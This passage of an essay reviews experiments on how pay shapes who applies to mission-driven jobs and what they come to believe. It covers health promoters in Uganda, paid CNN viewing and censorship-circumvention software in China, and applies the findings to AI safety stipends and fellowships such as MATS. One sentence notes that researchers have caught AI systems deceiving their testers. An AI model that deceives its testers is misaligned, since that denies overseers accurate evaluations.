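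Very few of the workers got the careers advertised on the poster. By 2019, five of the original 307 had applied for higher-level training, and three had secured a place and study leave. A career prospect can evidently affect who applies even when few people benefit from it, and the same may be true of the jobs that AI safety programs can lead to.

### What high pay suggested to applicants in Uganda

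Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found a less encouraging result for a similar job. The charity BRAC was recruiting women in Ugandan villages to visit households and give health advice. The women received no salary but could sell soap, salt, painkillers and other goods at a profit. They earned between 7,000 and 200,000 Ugandan shillings a month, and 30,000 on average.

Earnings varied so much that Deserranno could truthfully advertise the same job in several ways. *Essays in Development Economics* (Deserranno 2015), the doctoral thesis containing an earlier version of the study, describes the leaflets. In some villages, they said that health promoters earned "up to" 200,000 shillings a month. In others, they gave the average of 30,000, and in others they said that promoters earned "at least" 7,000. The experiment covered 315 villages with one post each, and BRAC filled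 301 of the posts.

The highest figure attracted about three applicants per post, compared with two for the lowest, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*. These averages are rounded, and *Financial Incentives as Signals* reports an increase of 36%. Women who saw the highest figure instead of the lowest were three times as likely to apply if they had never volunteered in health care, but 36% less likely if they had.

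In the simple model, more money makes a job more attractive to everyone, so it cannot explain why former volunteers stayed away. Deserranno argues that the advertised earnings changed what people thought the job was. She tested this by showing the same leaflets to 6,844 women in other villages and asking half of them about the work. Around 40% of those who saw the lowest figure thought people did the job mainly for money, compared with 47% of those who saw the highest. Women who saw the highest figure also expected promoters to spend more of their time selling.

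A modest change of this kind could reverse the earlier example's result. Suppose the $10,000 stipend made the program seem less serious, so that committed students valued its mission at $9,000 instead of $12,000. The ten able, committed students would then need a stipend of $11,000, so they would not apply. Ordinary students would fill the ten places, and on average only one of them would be committed.

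In Uganda, the women BRAC hired after advertising higher earnings were also less committed. When Deserranno let them donate privately to a health charity, those recruited with the highest earnings figure gave 55% less than those recruited with the lowest. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Some had probably expected to earn more than they did, since actual pay was the same for everyone. But the gap in quitting shrank by 40% once Deserranno accounted for prosociality, so a good part of it seems to come from the kind of women the leaflet attracted. BRAC has since started describing the role as volunteering and saying less about earnings.

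An AI safety program may well create this kind of disappointment if it leads people to expect a job in the field, because many newcomers struggle to find one. The stipend does not create it as long as the program pays what it advertised.

### People who join without knowing what they are joining

People often have to decide whether to apply before they know if a program will suit them. In *Who Opts In*, Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2025) studied this problem in theory and in experiments, with examples such as payments to join a medical trial and signing bonuses for new employees. They found that these payments mostly increase participation among people who find it harder to learn what they are getting into.

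In a simple example with invented numbers, half of all students would enjoy a reading group and value it at $1,000, while the other half would find it so tedious that attending would be like losing $3,000. Of 200 students, 100 know the subject well enough to tell which half they are in, and the other 100 do not.

If the stipend is $500, the 50 informed students who would enjoy the group join. The uninformed students stay away because each faces an even chance of gaining $1,500 or losing $2,500. If the stipend is $1,500, the same 50 informed students join, and the 50 who would dislike the group still stay away. All 100 uninformed students also join, since each has an even chance of gaining $2,500 or losing $1,500. The group grows from 50 people to 150, including 50 who will dislike it and regret joining.

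The 2018 working paper *Who Opts In* reports that people attracted by higher payments were more likely to regret their decision. The effect was stronger when information was harder to obtain. An open first session might therefore weaken the effect, because students could find out what the discussions were like before committing.

This suggests that AI safety stipends most influence people who know little about the subject. Someone who has read a book on AI risk can guess whether she wants to discuss it for eight weeks, but a student who has never heard of it may join for the $500. Students who regret joining could then make the discussions dull, as the Penn organizer feared.

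### Why the results differ

In both Zambia and Uganda, the average applicant seems to have cared somewhat less about the community when the advertisement stressed personal gain, although the evidence for this is much stronger in Uganda. Deserranno's thesis contrasted her Ugandan findings with an early version of the Zambian study, *Do-gooders and go-getters* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2014), which reported that career incentives attracted better-qualified applicants without displacing prosocial ones. The final version of the Zambian paper instead reports that the average applicant was less prosocial under career incentives and that selection removed the difference.

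The results of the two studies still differ on who got the jobs. BRAC usually had only two or three applicants per post, whereas the Zambian panels interviewed almost five. BRAC also had less to gain from a larger pool, because its applicants' education and income were about the same whichever leaflet they had seen, perhaps because the women in these villages differed little in either. When it advertised higher pay, BRAC lost some of its most prosocial candidates and does not seem to have gained more skilled ones.

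Deserranno puts more weight on what applicants knew beforehand. The jobs in Mexico and Zambia were salaried government posts with a familiar employer, so people had little need to guess the employer's intentions. In Uganda, nobody in the villages had dealt with BRAC before, and part of the job was selling groceries. This explanation is reasonable, though the Zambian job was also new, and people there could have drawn inferences from the career posters too.

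The size of the difference in pay may also matter. The highest figure in Uganda was almost 30 times the lowest, and more than the 175,000 shillings a month that women in the sample earned on average from their main work. Depending on the leaflet, the job could look close to volunteering or like a good living. MATS's cut from $40 to $30 an hour was proportionally much smaller, and probably changed few applicants' minds about what kind of program it was.

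Deserranno also measured motivation better, using past volunteering and gifts of real money. The studies in Mexico and Zambia relied on what people said or how they did on an exam while they were trying to get a job. The household visits in Zambia are more convincing than the questionnaire because they record what the workers did after they were hired.

Better recruitment does not always produce better services. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a set of slides on agricultural extension workers in Sierra Leone, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues report "no good news" about recruitment. They found that community monitoring and financial incentives mattered more, and that the money did little to crowd out other motives.

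### What carries over to AI safety programs

MATS admits only 4–7% of its applicants, so it is much more selective than the Zambian panels. If higher pay attracted hundreds of people with little interest in AI risk, MATS would reject most of them. A fall in the average applicant's commitment would then be weak evidence about participants' commitment. MATS also scores applicants for theory-of-change alignment, which should remove some of the indifferent ones.

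But selectivity protects a program only if able people who don't care about the mission have better options, as they usually do when the program is a nonprofit fellowship. The MATS stipend for winter 2027 is about $37 an hour, so an engineer who could earn several times that at a software company probably has a reason other than money to apply. Anthropic's fellowship pays $3,850 a week and offers a substantial chance of a well-paid job afterwards, which makes it closer to the $25,000 stipend in the example. It might be the best offer available to someone with excellent skills and no interest in catastrophic risk. Anthropic would have to identify such people by their motivation, which is harder to test than their programming.

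The stipend and the career prospect can also work together. An engineer who wouldn't leave a job for $37 an hour alone might leave if MATS could get him into an AI company. The Zambian result was favorable partly because career-minded people could still do the job well and tended to stay. But in AI safety, ambition may lead a fellow into capabilities work, which a donor worried about catastrophe would consider worse than if the fellow had never applied.

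Higher stipends do not by themselves show that programs are attracting less committed people. In Besley and Ghatak's model, when profit-seeking employers become more productive and compete for scarce workers, mission-driven organizations eventually have to pay more to keep even their motivated staff. As salaries at AI companies rise, a nonprofit may need to offer a higher stipend to attract the same people as before.

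Reading groups have more in common with BRAC. A student club that accepts nearly everyone gets roughly the average applicant, so a stipend that attracts less interested people will lower the group's average interest. New students also know little about the club and may judge it by the stipend. The Ugandan women took high pay as a sign that a job was less about helping people. Students could do the same, or they could decide, as one MATS alumnus did, that a program that pays must be serious.

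These experiments are only partly comparable to AI safety programs. The women in Uganda and the applicants in Zambia presumably all agreed that sick children need care, and differed in how much they wanted to provide it. A student who joins a reading group for $500 may care about other people as much as the organizers do but doubt that AI is dangerous. None of these experiments measured how pay affects the share of applicants with such doubts.

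## Experiments on whether payment changes what people believe

Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous may join a reading group for a $500 stipend and then change her mind. Money could affect her beliefs in several ways. The stipend pays her to hear arguments that AI is dangerous. If she later takes a paid job running such groups, she has to defend those arguments to other students. Researchers do much the same when they explain to funders why a project would reduce the danger. If she hopes for a career in the field, her future income depends partly on believing, or at least appearing to believe, that AI is dangerous.

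Political scientists, psychologists and economists have run experiments on situations like each of these, though the topics were things like television news and edible insects rather than AI.

### Paid to listen

In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, to watch its more liberal rival CNN. They explain the design in an interview, Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Using data from internet-connected televisions, they found households that watched a lot of Fox and hardly any CNN, and asked viewers in them whether they would watch a new channel for money. They randomly split those who were willing into two groups, paid one $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks, and did not offer the other group this payment. To earn the money, viewers had to answer quiz questions about the programs, and on average they got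 12.4 out of 15 right.

According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the 304 people in the paid group watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week, and the comparison group had 459 members. On average, each paid viewer earned about $350 for 23 hours. Penn's reading group offered a fairly similar deal of $500 for roughly the same number of hours.

Columbia Journalism Review (2022) reports that 92% of these viewers called themselves Republicans and that they said they watched 14 hours of Fox a week. Yet when Broockman and Kalla surveyed them shortly after the payments ended, those paid to watch CNN were less likely than the others to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent mail-in ballots, or that Donald Trump's campaign was taking significant precautions against Covid at its rallies. The groups differed by six or seven points on some questions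 and by more on a few. The paid viewers also felt slightly less warmly towards Trump, by 3 points on a rating scale.

The viewers did not change their votes, their party loyalty, or their views on race, climate and policing. Four weeks of paid viewing affected their beliefs about current events more than their values. Beliefs about AI risk involve both facts and values. A student can learn from a reading that researchers have caught AI systems deceiving their testers, but whether she thinks preventing extinction should come before fighting malaria depends more on her values, which a few weeks of reading might not change.

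The paid viewers became more likely to think that Fox would not report it if Trump did something bad, but their opinion of CNN did not improve. If they had only been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, they would probably have given more favorable answers about CNN too. A student could similarly learn a lot from a reading group without coming to like the people who run it.

Broockman and Kalla surveyed the viewers again several months later. Kalla told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive but that many of the effects seemed to have faded. Most of the viewers had presumably gone back to watching Fox.

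Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, found longer-lasting changes with much smaller payments. In late 2015 they recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing and set aside 331 who already had software to bypass the government's internet censorship. They gave about two thirds of the rest, chosen at random, a free 18-month subscription to such software, worth $25 a month.

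They also encouraged a random two thirds of the students, some with the software and some without, to read foreign news. For two months they sent these students newsletters about foreign news sites. Over the next two months, the students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition.

Only 55% of the students given the software for free without encouragement activated it, and those who did spent virtually no time on foreign news. The newsletters made little difference. Once the quizzes began, the encouraged students who had activated the software read the *New York Times* for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and many kept reading after the quizzes stopped. Averaged over everyone given the software, encouragement added 3.4 minutes of reading a week after the payments ended, or about three hours over the following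 13 months.

This went with large changes in opinion. In April 2017, students with both software and encouragement rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than students who had not been reading foreign news. They expected the Chinese economy to grow by 5.9% that year, while the others expected 6.8%. Chen and Yang paid for accurate forecasts, so students had a reason to give their real opinions. Chen and Yang's 2018 draft ranks students on all the outcomes together, and the median student with both software and encouragement rose from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

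This experiment is close to a randomized test of stipends, which AI safety programs have never run. All the students with the software could read the *New York Times* for free, but hardly any did so without encouragement. The offer of money alone does not seem to have changed beliefs. Some students without the software got the same newsletters and quizzes, and their views hardly differed from those of students who got neither. However, the students who got quizzes without the software could rarely have earned the money, because they could not open the page with the answers.

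No one could earn more than $10 from the four quizzes. At the end, about 23% of the students with software and encouragement paid to renew their subscriptions. A stipend might work the same way on a student who had assumed AI safety was dull or silly. She might come for the money, find the subject interesting, and join the next group unpaid.

The students still held their new opinions 13 months after the quiz payments ended, but the free software kept working until just before the last survey, so they could go on reading for most of that time. The Fox viewers probably stopped watching CNN when they stopped being paid to. A student who leaves a reading group after eight weeks and never thinks about AI again may be more like the Fox viewers, while one who makes friends there and signs up for another course is more like the students in Beijing.

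Beliefs changed most among students who knew least at the start and among those who had thought best of the government. If beliefs about AI change in the same way, a stipend should convert more people in a reading group of newcomers than at ML Safety Scholars, where few of the graduates were new to the subject.

The students' beliefs did not always become more accurate. Their forecasts for American growth were already too high, and those who read foreign news raised them further. These readers also became slightly too pessimistic about the Shanghai stock market. People whom researchers paid to read a source moved towards its outlook, whether or not it was accurate. The same could happen with a reading list on AI risk, so a change of mind is not in itself evidence that the readings are right.

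Chen and Yang also checked whether students were hiding their real opinions. They gave some students four harmless statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Other students got the same four plus a statement of complete trust in the central government. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agreed with the extra statement, without revealing any one student's opinion. By this method, 69.7% did not completely trust the government, compared with 68.9% when students were asked directly. An AI safety program could use this method to estimate how many participants only claim to be worried.

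Much of the material in both experiments was facts that people's usual news sources had left out. Readings on AI risk contain some facts of this kind, but their main conclusion is a forecast that nobody can yet check, and a student can find the objections online in a few minutes. This is a reason to expect a smaller change in beliefs than Chen and Yang found.

### Paid to argue

In the best-known experiment on paying people to speak against their own opinion, the smaller payment changed more minds. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959), Stanford students spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools, then another half hour giving wooden pegs quarter turns. The experimenter then said his usual assistant was away and offered to hire the student to tell the next participant, actually an accomplice, that the tasks had been fun.

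Some students got $1 for praising the tasks and others got $20, worth more than $200 today. A control group did the tasks but didn't have to praise them. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked them to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting). The control group's average was −0.45 and the $20 group's was −0.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The $1 group's average was +1.35.

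Festinger explained this by *cognitive dissonance*, the tension between thoughts that do not fit together. He and Carlsmith expressed its strength as:

D / (D + C)

D stands for the thoughts that conflict with what a person has said, and C for those that justify having said it, such as the pay. If D is 4 for every student, and C is 1 for a student paid $1 and 12 for a student paid $20, then the dissonance, D/(D + C), is 0.8 for the first student and 0.25 for the second. The student paid $1 lacks the good excuse for a small lie that $20 provides, and can ease the dissonance by deciding that the pegs were quite interesting.

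If this theory is right, a badly paid organizer with doubts about AI risk is more likely to talk herself out of her doubts than a well-paid one. The organizers Rosenfeld met would fit the theory, since they promoted longtermism for the money and kept their doubts.

But Festinger and Carlsmith analyzed only 20 students in each group, after excluding 11 of the original 71. Seven of the 11 had been in the $1 group, including one who refused the job and two who told the accomplice that the tasks were boring. Excluding people who would not go along with the lie may have made the rest of the $1 group look easier to persuade than students in general.

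The result also applies only to people who take the money. Festinger and Carlsmith describe an earlier study by Kelman, in which a larger reward changed opinions less but got more people to comply. A larger stipend could therefore convert a smaller share of participants but more people overall. For example, if a $250 stipend attracted 20 doubtful students and converted 8 (40%), while a $1,000 stipend attracted 60 and converted 12 (20%), the larger stipend would produce four more believers.

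A larger recent test has weakened the theory. Psychologists often study dissonance with a method called *induced compliance*, in which they ask people to write an essay against their own opinion and vary how free those people feel to refuse. The theory predicts that people who feel free will change their minds more, because they have no excuse for what they wrote. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tried this in many laboratories and found no significant difference in attitude change between people with more choice and people with less. However, people who wrote against their own opinion did change their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay.

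They varied choice rather than pay, so they did not repeat the experiment with $1 and $20, but their results remove much of the reason to expect a small stipend to persuade people better than a large one. In a reply to other researchers' comments, Sleegers (2024) and his co-authors add that many earlier studies of the method were too small to be reliable. People do still move towards a view when they have to argue for it, perhaps because they think of new reasons to hold it.

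Debating competitions offer a more natural test of this, because organizers assign sides at random shortly before a debate. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied experienced debaters at international competitions. Their beliefs about the facts shifted to favor their assigned side, and they grew more confident in that side's position. These effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they remained after an hour of argument with the other side and when the researchers increased the reward for accurate answers tenfold. An earlier version of the paper (2019) also reports a change in which causes debaters were willing to give money to.

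Debaters know that their sides were assigned at random, and they may have to argue the opposite the next day. A student organizer chose her job and argues for the same view every week for a year, so she might persuade herself more thoroughly. But she does not have to win, and a good facilitator invites criticism and spends much of the session listening to it. The debaters were also not paid to take their sides, which suggests that a volunteer organizer would be about as likely to persuade herself as a paid one, though pay matters if she would not have taken the post without it.

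Applicants to MATS may persuade themselves a little before the program pays them anything. An applicant with doubts still has to explain why her research would help, so she spends some time making the best case she can. Some rejected applicants may also have ended up more convinced than before. Researchers who compared fellows only with rejected applicants would miss this effect, because both groups had written applications.

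### When future income depends on the answer

People can also skew the evidence they look at before they have to say anything. Sandro Ambuehl, one of the economists behind *Who Opts In*, studied this by offering people money to eat insects. Some could choose a video to watch before deciding. According to econlife, an economics blog, the people offered the most money were more likely to choose a video in favor of eating the insects.

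Ambuehl's draft *An Offer You Can't Refuse?*, excerpted in Boing Boing's *EAT BUGS* (2015), describes an experiment in which participants gave the lowest sum they would accept to eat insects. A high offer lowered this minimum among participants who could choose a video, compared with its effect on those who could not. Together, the money and the video made eating insects itself seem less unpleasant.

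Offering a stipend might similarly lower the minimum an applicant would accept. Someone who hears that a fellowship pays well may look for reasons to like it, find some, and end up willing to attend for less. MATS asked its alumni for their minimum only after paying them, so the offer could have caused part of their enthusiasm.

In another of Ambuehl's experiments, participants searched a grid of 450 letters for Gs and Bs. Some learned before the search that a reward or penalty was at stake, and others only afterwards. Knowing in advance distorted the search, and people who stood to gain more tended to miscount. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy and colleagues found a similar effect among people advising a client on which of two investments to choose. Some advisers learned before assessing the investments that they would receive a bonus for recommending one of them. They gave biased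 advice more often than advisers who had already formed an opinion when they learned of the bonus.

If this finding applies to AI safety programs, students would judge AI risk more fairly by considering the arguments before hearing about the money. Recruiters usually mention the money first. The Atlas Fellowship's notice, for example, opened with the scholarship.

Looking for encouraging information can be rational. Someone with a very large offer will probably eat the insects anyway, and may reasonably want a video that makes it easier. But Ambuehl's participants did not predict the effect in other people, even though he paid them for accurate predictions, so they seem to have been unaware of it. This would be a problem for any survey that asks participants whether money influenced their beliefs, because they could honestly answer no and be wrong.

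A student could change her mind a lot in this way without accepting any bad arguments. Suppose she starts with a 20% estimate that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. She could read four essays that each double the odds and four that each halve them. If she reads all eight, her estimate ends up back at 20%. If she hopes for a job in the field and reads the four alarming essays but only one of the others, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1, and her estimate becomes 67%. She has weighed each essay correctly but has not accounted for how she chose them.

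A one-sided reading list would affect students the same way whether or not they cared about the money. At ML Safety Scholars, for example, Woodside chose what the students read. The career prospect matters more after the program, when people choose their own reading.

A career at an AI company could have the opposite effect. An alumnus who works on capabilities has a financial reason to prefer arguments that the danger is small, or that a careful company should build advanced AI before a careless one does. If he becomes less worried over the years, his salary may be part of the reason.

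Participants in Ambuehl's experiments did not have to believe anything to get paid, and those who ate an insect soon learned whether it was as bad as they had feared. A student who takes up a career in AI safety may wait decades to learn whether her fears were justified, so a mistaken belief could last much longer.

### Modest stipends, large stipends and careers

A modest stipend for a reading group should convert some of the students who come only for the money, provided they do the reading. Estimates of how many differ widely between the two media experiments. If the readings worked about as well as CNN did on the questions where the groups differed by six or seven points, they would convert six or seven of every 100 doubtful students, some perhaps only temporarily. Chen and Yang estimated that actively using the software changed the views of about 45% of those who did not already hold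 the view in question, which would mean about 45 converts per 100.

Paying 100 such students $500 each would cost $50,000. That is about $7,700 per convert at the lower rate and $1,100 at the higher one, not counting stipends for students who would have come anyway. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon would probably consider either amount small, while a critic like Andreessen would object to both.

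The two theories predict different effects from a large stipend. Festinger's implies that a well-paid participant needs no other reason to be there, so she can keep her doubts. Ambuehl's results suggest that people who are offered a large sum look for reasons to accept it. Both effects could occur in the same person, Ambuehl's before she decides to join and Festinger's after she has done something she disagrees with. Ambuehl's seems more likely to matter at a research fellowship, because a doubtful fellow can spend all day on experiments without having to claim that extinction is likely.

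Of 63 ML Safety Scholars graduates, 44 came away thinking AI safety more important. This does not help to choose between these theories, because the graduates had the stipend, the readings and the hope of a career all at once.

A career should have the largest effect on belief, but the evidence for this is the least direct. People who want one have a reason to seek out favorable evidence for years, and many of the jobs require them to defend the view to students, donors or officials. This makes Rosenfeld's worry about motivated reasoning more plausible for someone who hopes to spend a working life in the field than for someone who wants $500. The evidence from debaters also suggests how pretending could turn into belief, since the easiest way to convince a hiring committee may be to convince oneself first.

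This counts as conversion only if the career prospect comes before the belief. A student would be a convert if she first took an interest because the jobs pay $350,000 and only then started to find the arguments good. If she was already convinced at 16, having a salary that depends on the belief may make her surer, but that strengthens a belief she already had.

### How far a few hours can stand for a summer

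The experiments are shorter than most AI safety programs. The table compares the approximate time participants spent on the material or task. The MATS figure assumes a 40-hour week.

| Setting | Hours | Period | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford students with spools and pegs | 1 | one session | the same day |
| Fox News viewers watching CNN | 23 | 4 weeks | several months after payment ended |
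| Beijing students reading the *New York Times* | 3–4 | about 15 months | 13 months after the last quiz |
| Penn reading group | 24 | 8 weeks | none published |
| ML Safety Scholars | 300 | 9–10 weeks | end of program |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 480 | 12 weeks | – |

The CNN experiment is therefore about as long as a reading group. Research fellowships are much longer, but fellows spend most of the extra time on code and papers. A MATS fellow might spend no more hours on the case for AI risk than a student in a good reading group, and probably knew the case before arriving.

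Belief also need not grow in proportion to hours of reading. A newcomer learns most of the surprising facts in the first few weeks. After that, the readings repeat themselves and she has time to think of objections. The Beijing students' three hours of reading the *New York Times* had a large effect partly because much of it was new to them.

The opinions tested in the laboratory were also easier to change. A student could decide that turning pegs was fairly interesting without changing her plans or having to defend the opinion later, but if she decides that preventing an AI catastrophe should be a top priority, she may have to change her degree or explain herself to her parents. That gives her more reason to resist the conclusion and, once she has acted on it, more reason to stick to it.

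The people around a participant also matter. The Fox viewers watched CNN at home, among people who mostly had not agreed to watch it, while MATS fellows live and work near people who already believe in AI risk. In Beijing, students passed on only a little of what they read. When one of them read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. But that student was one reader among roommates who might have had no interest in the subject, whereas a fellow who doubts AI risk may be surrounded by people who believe in it.
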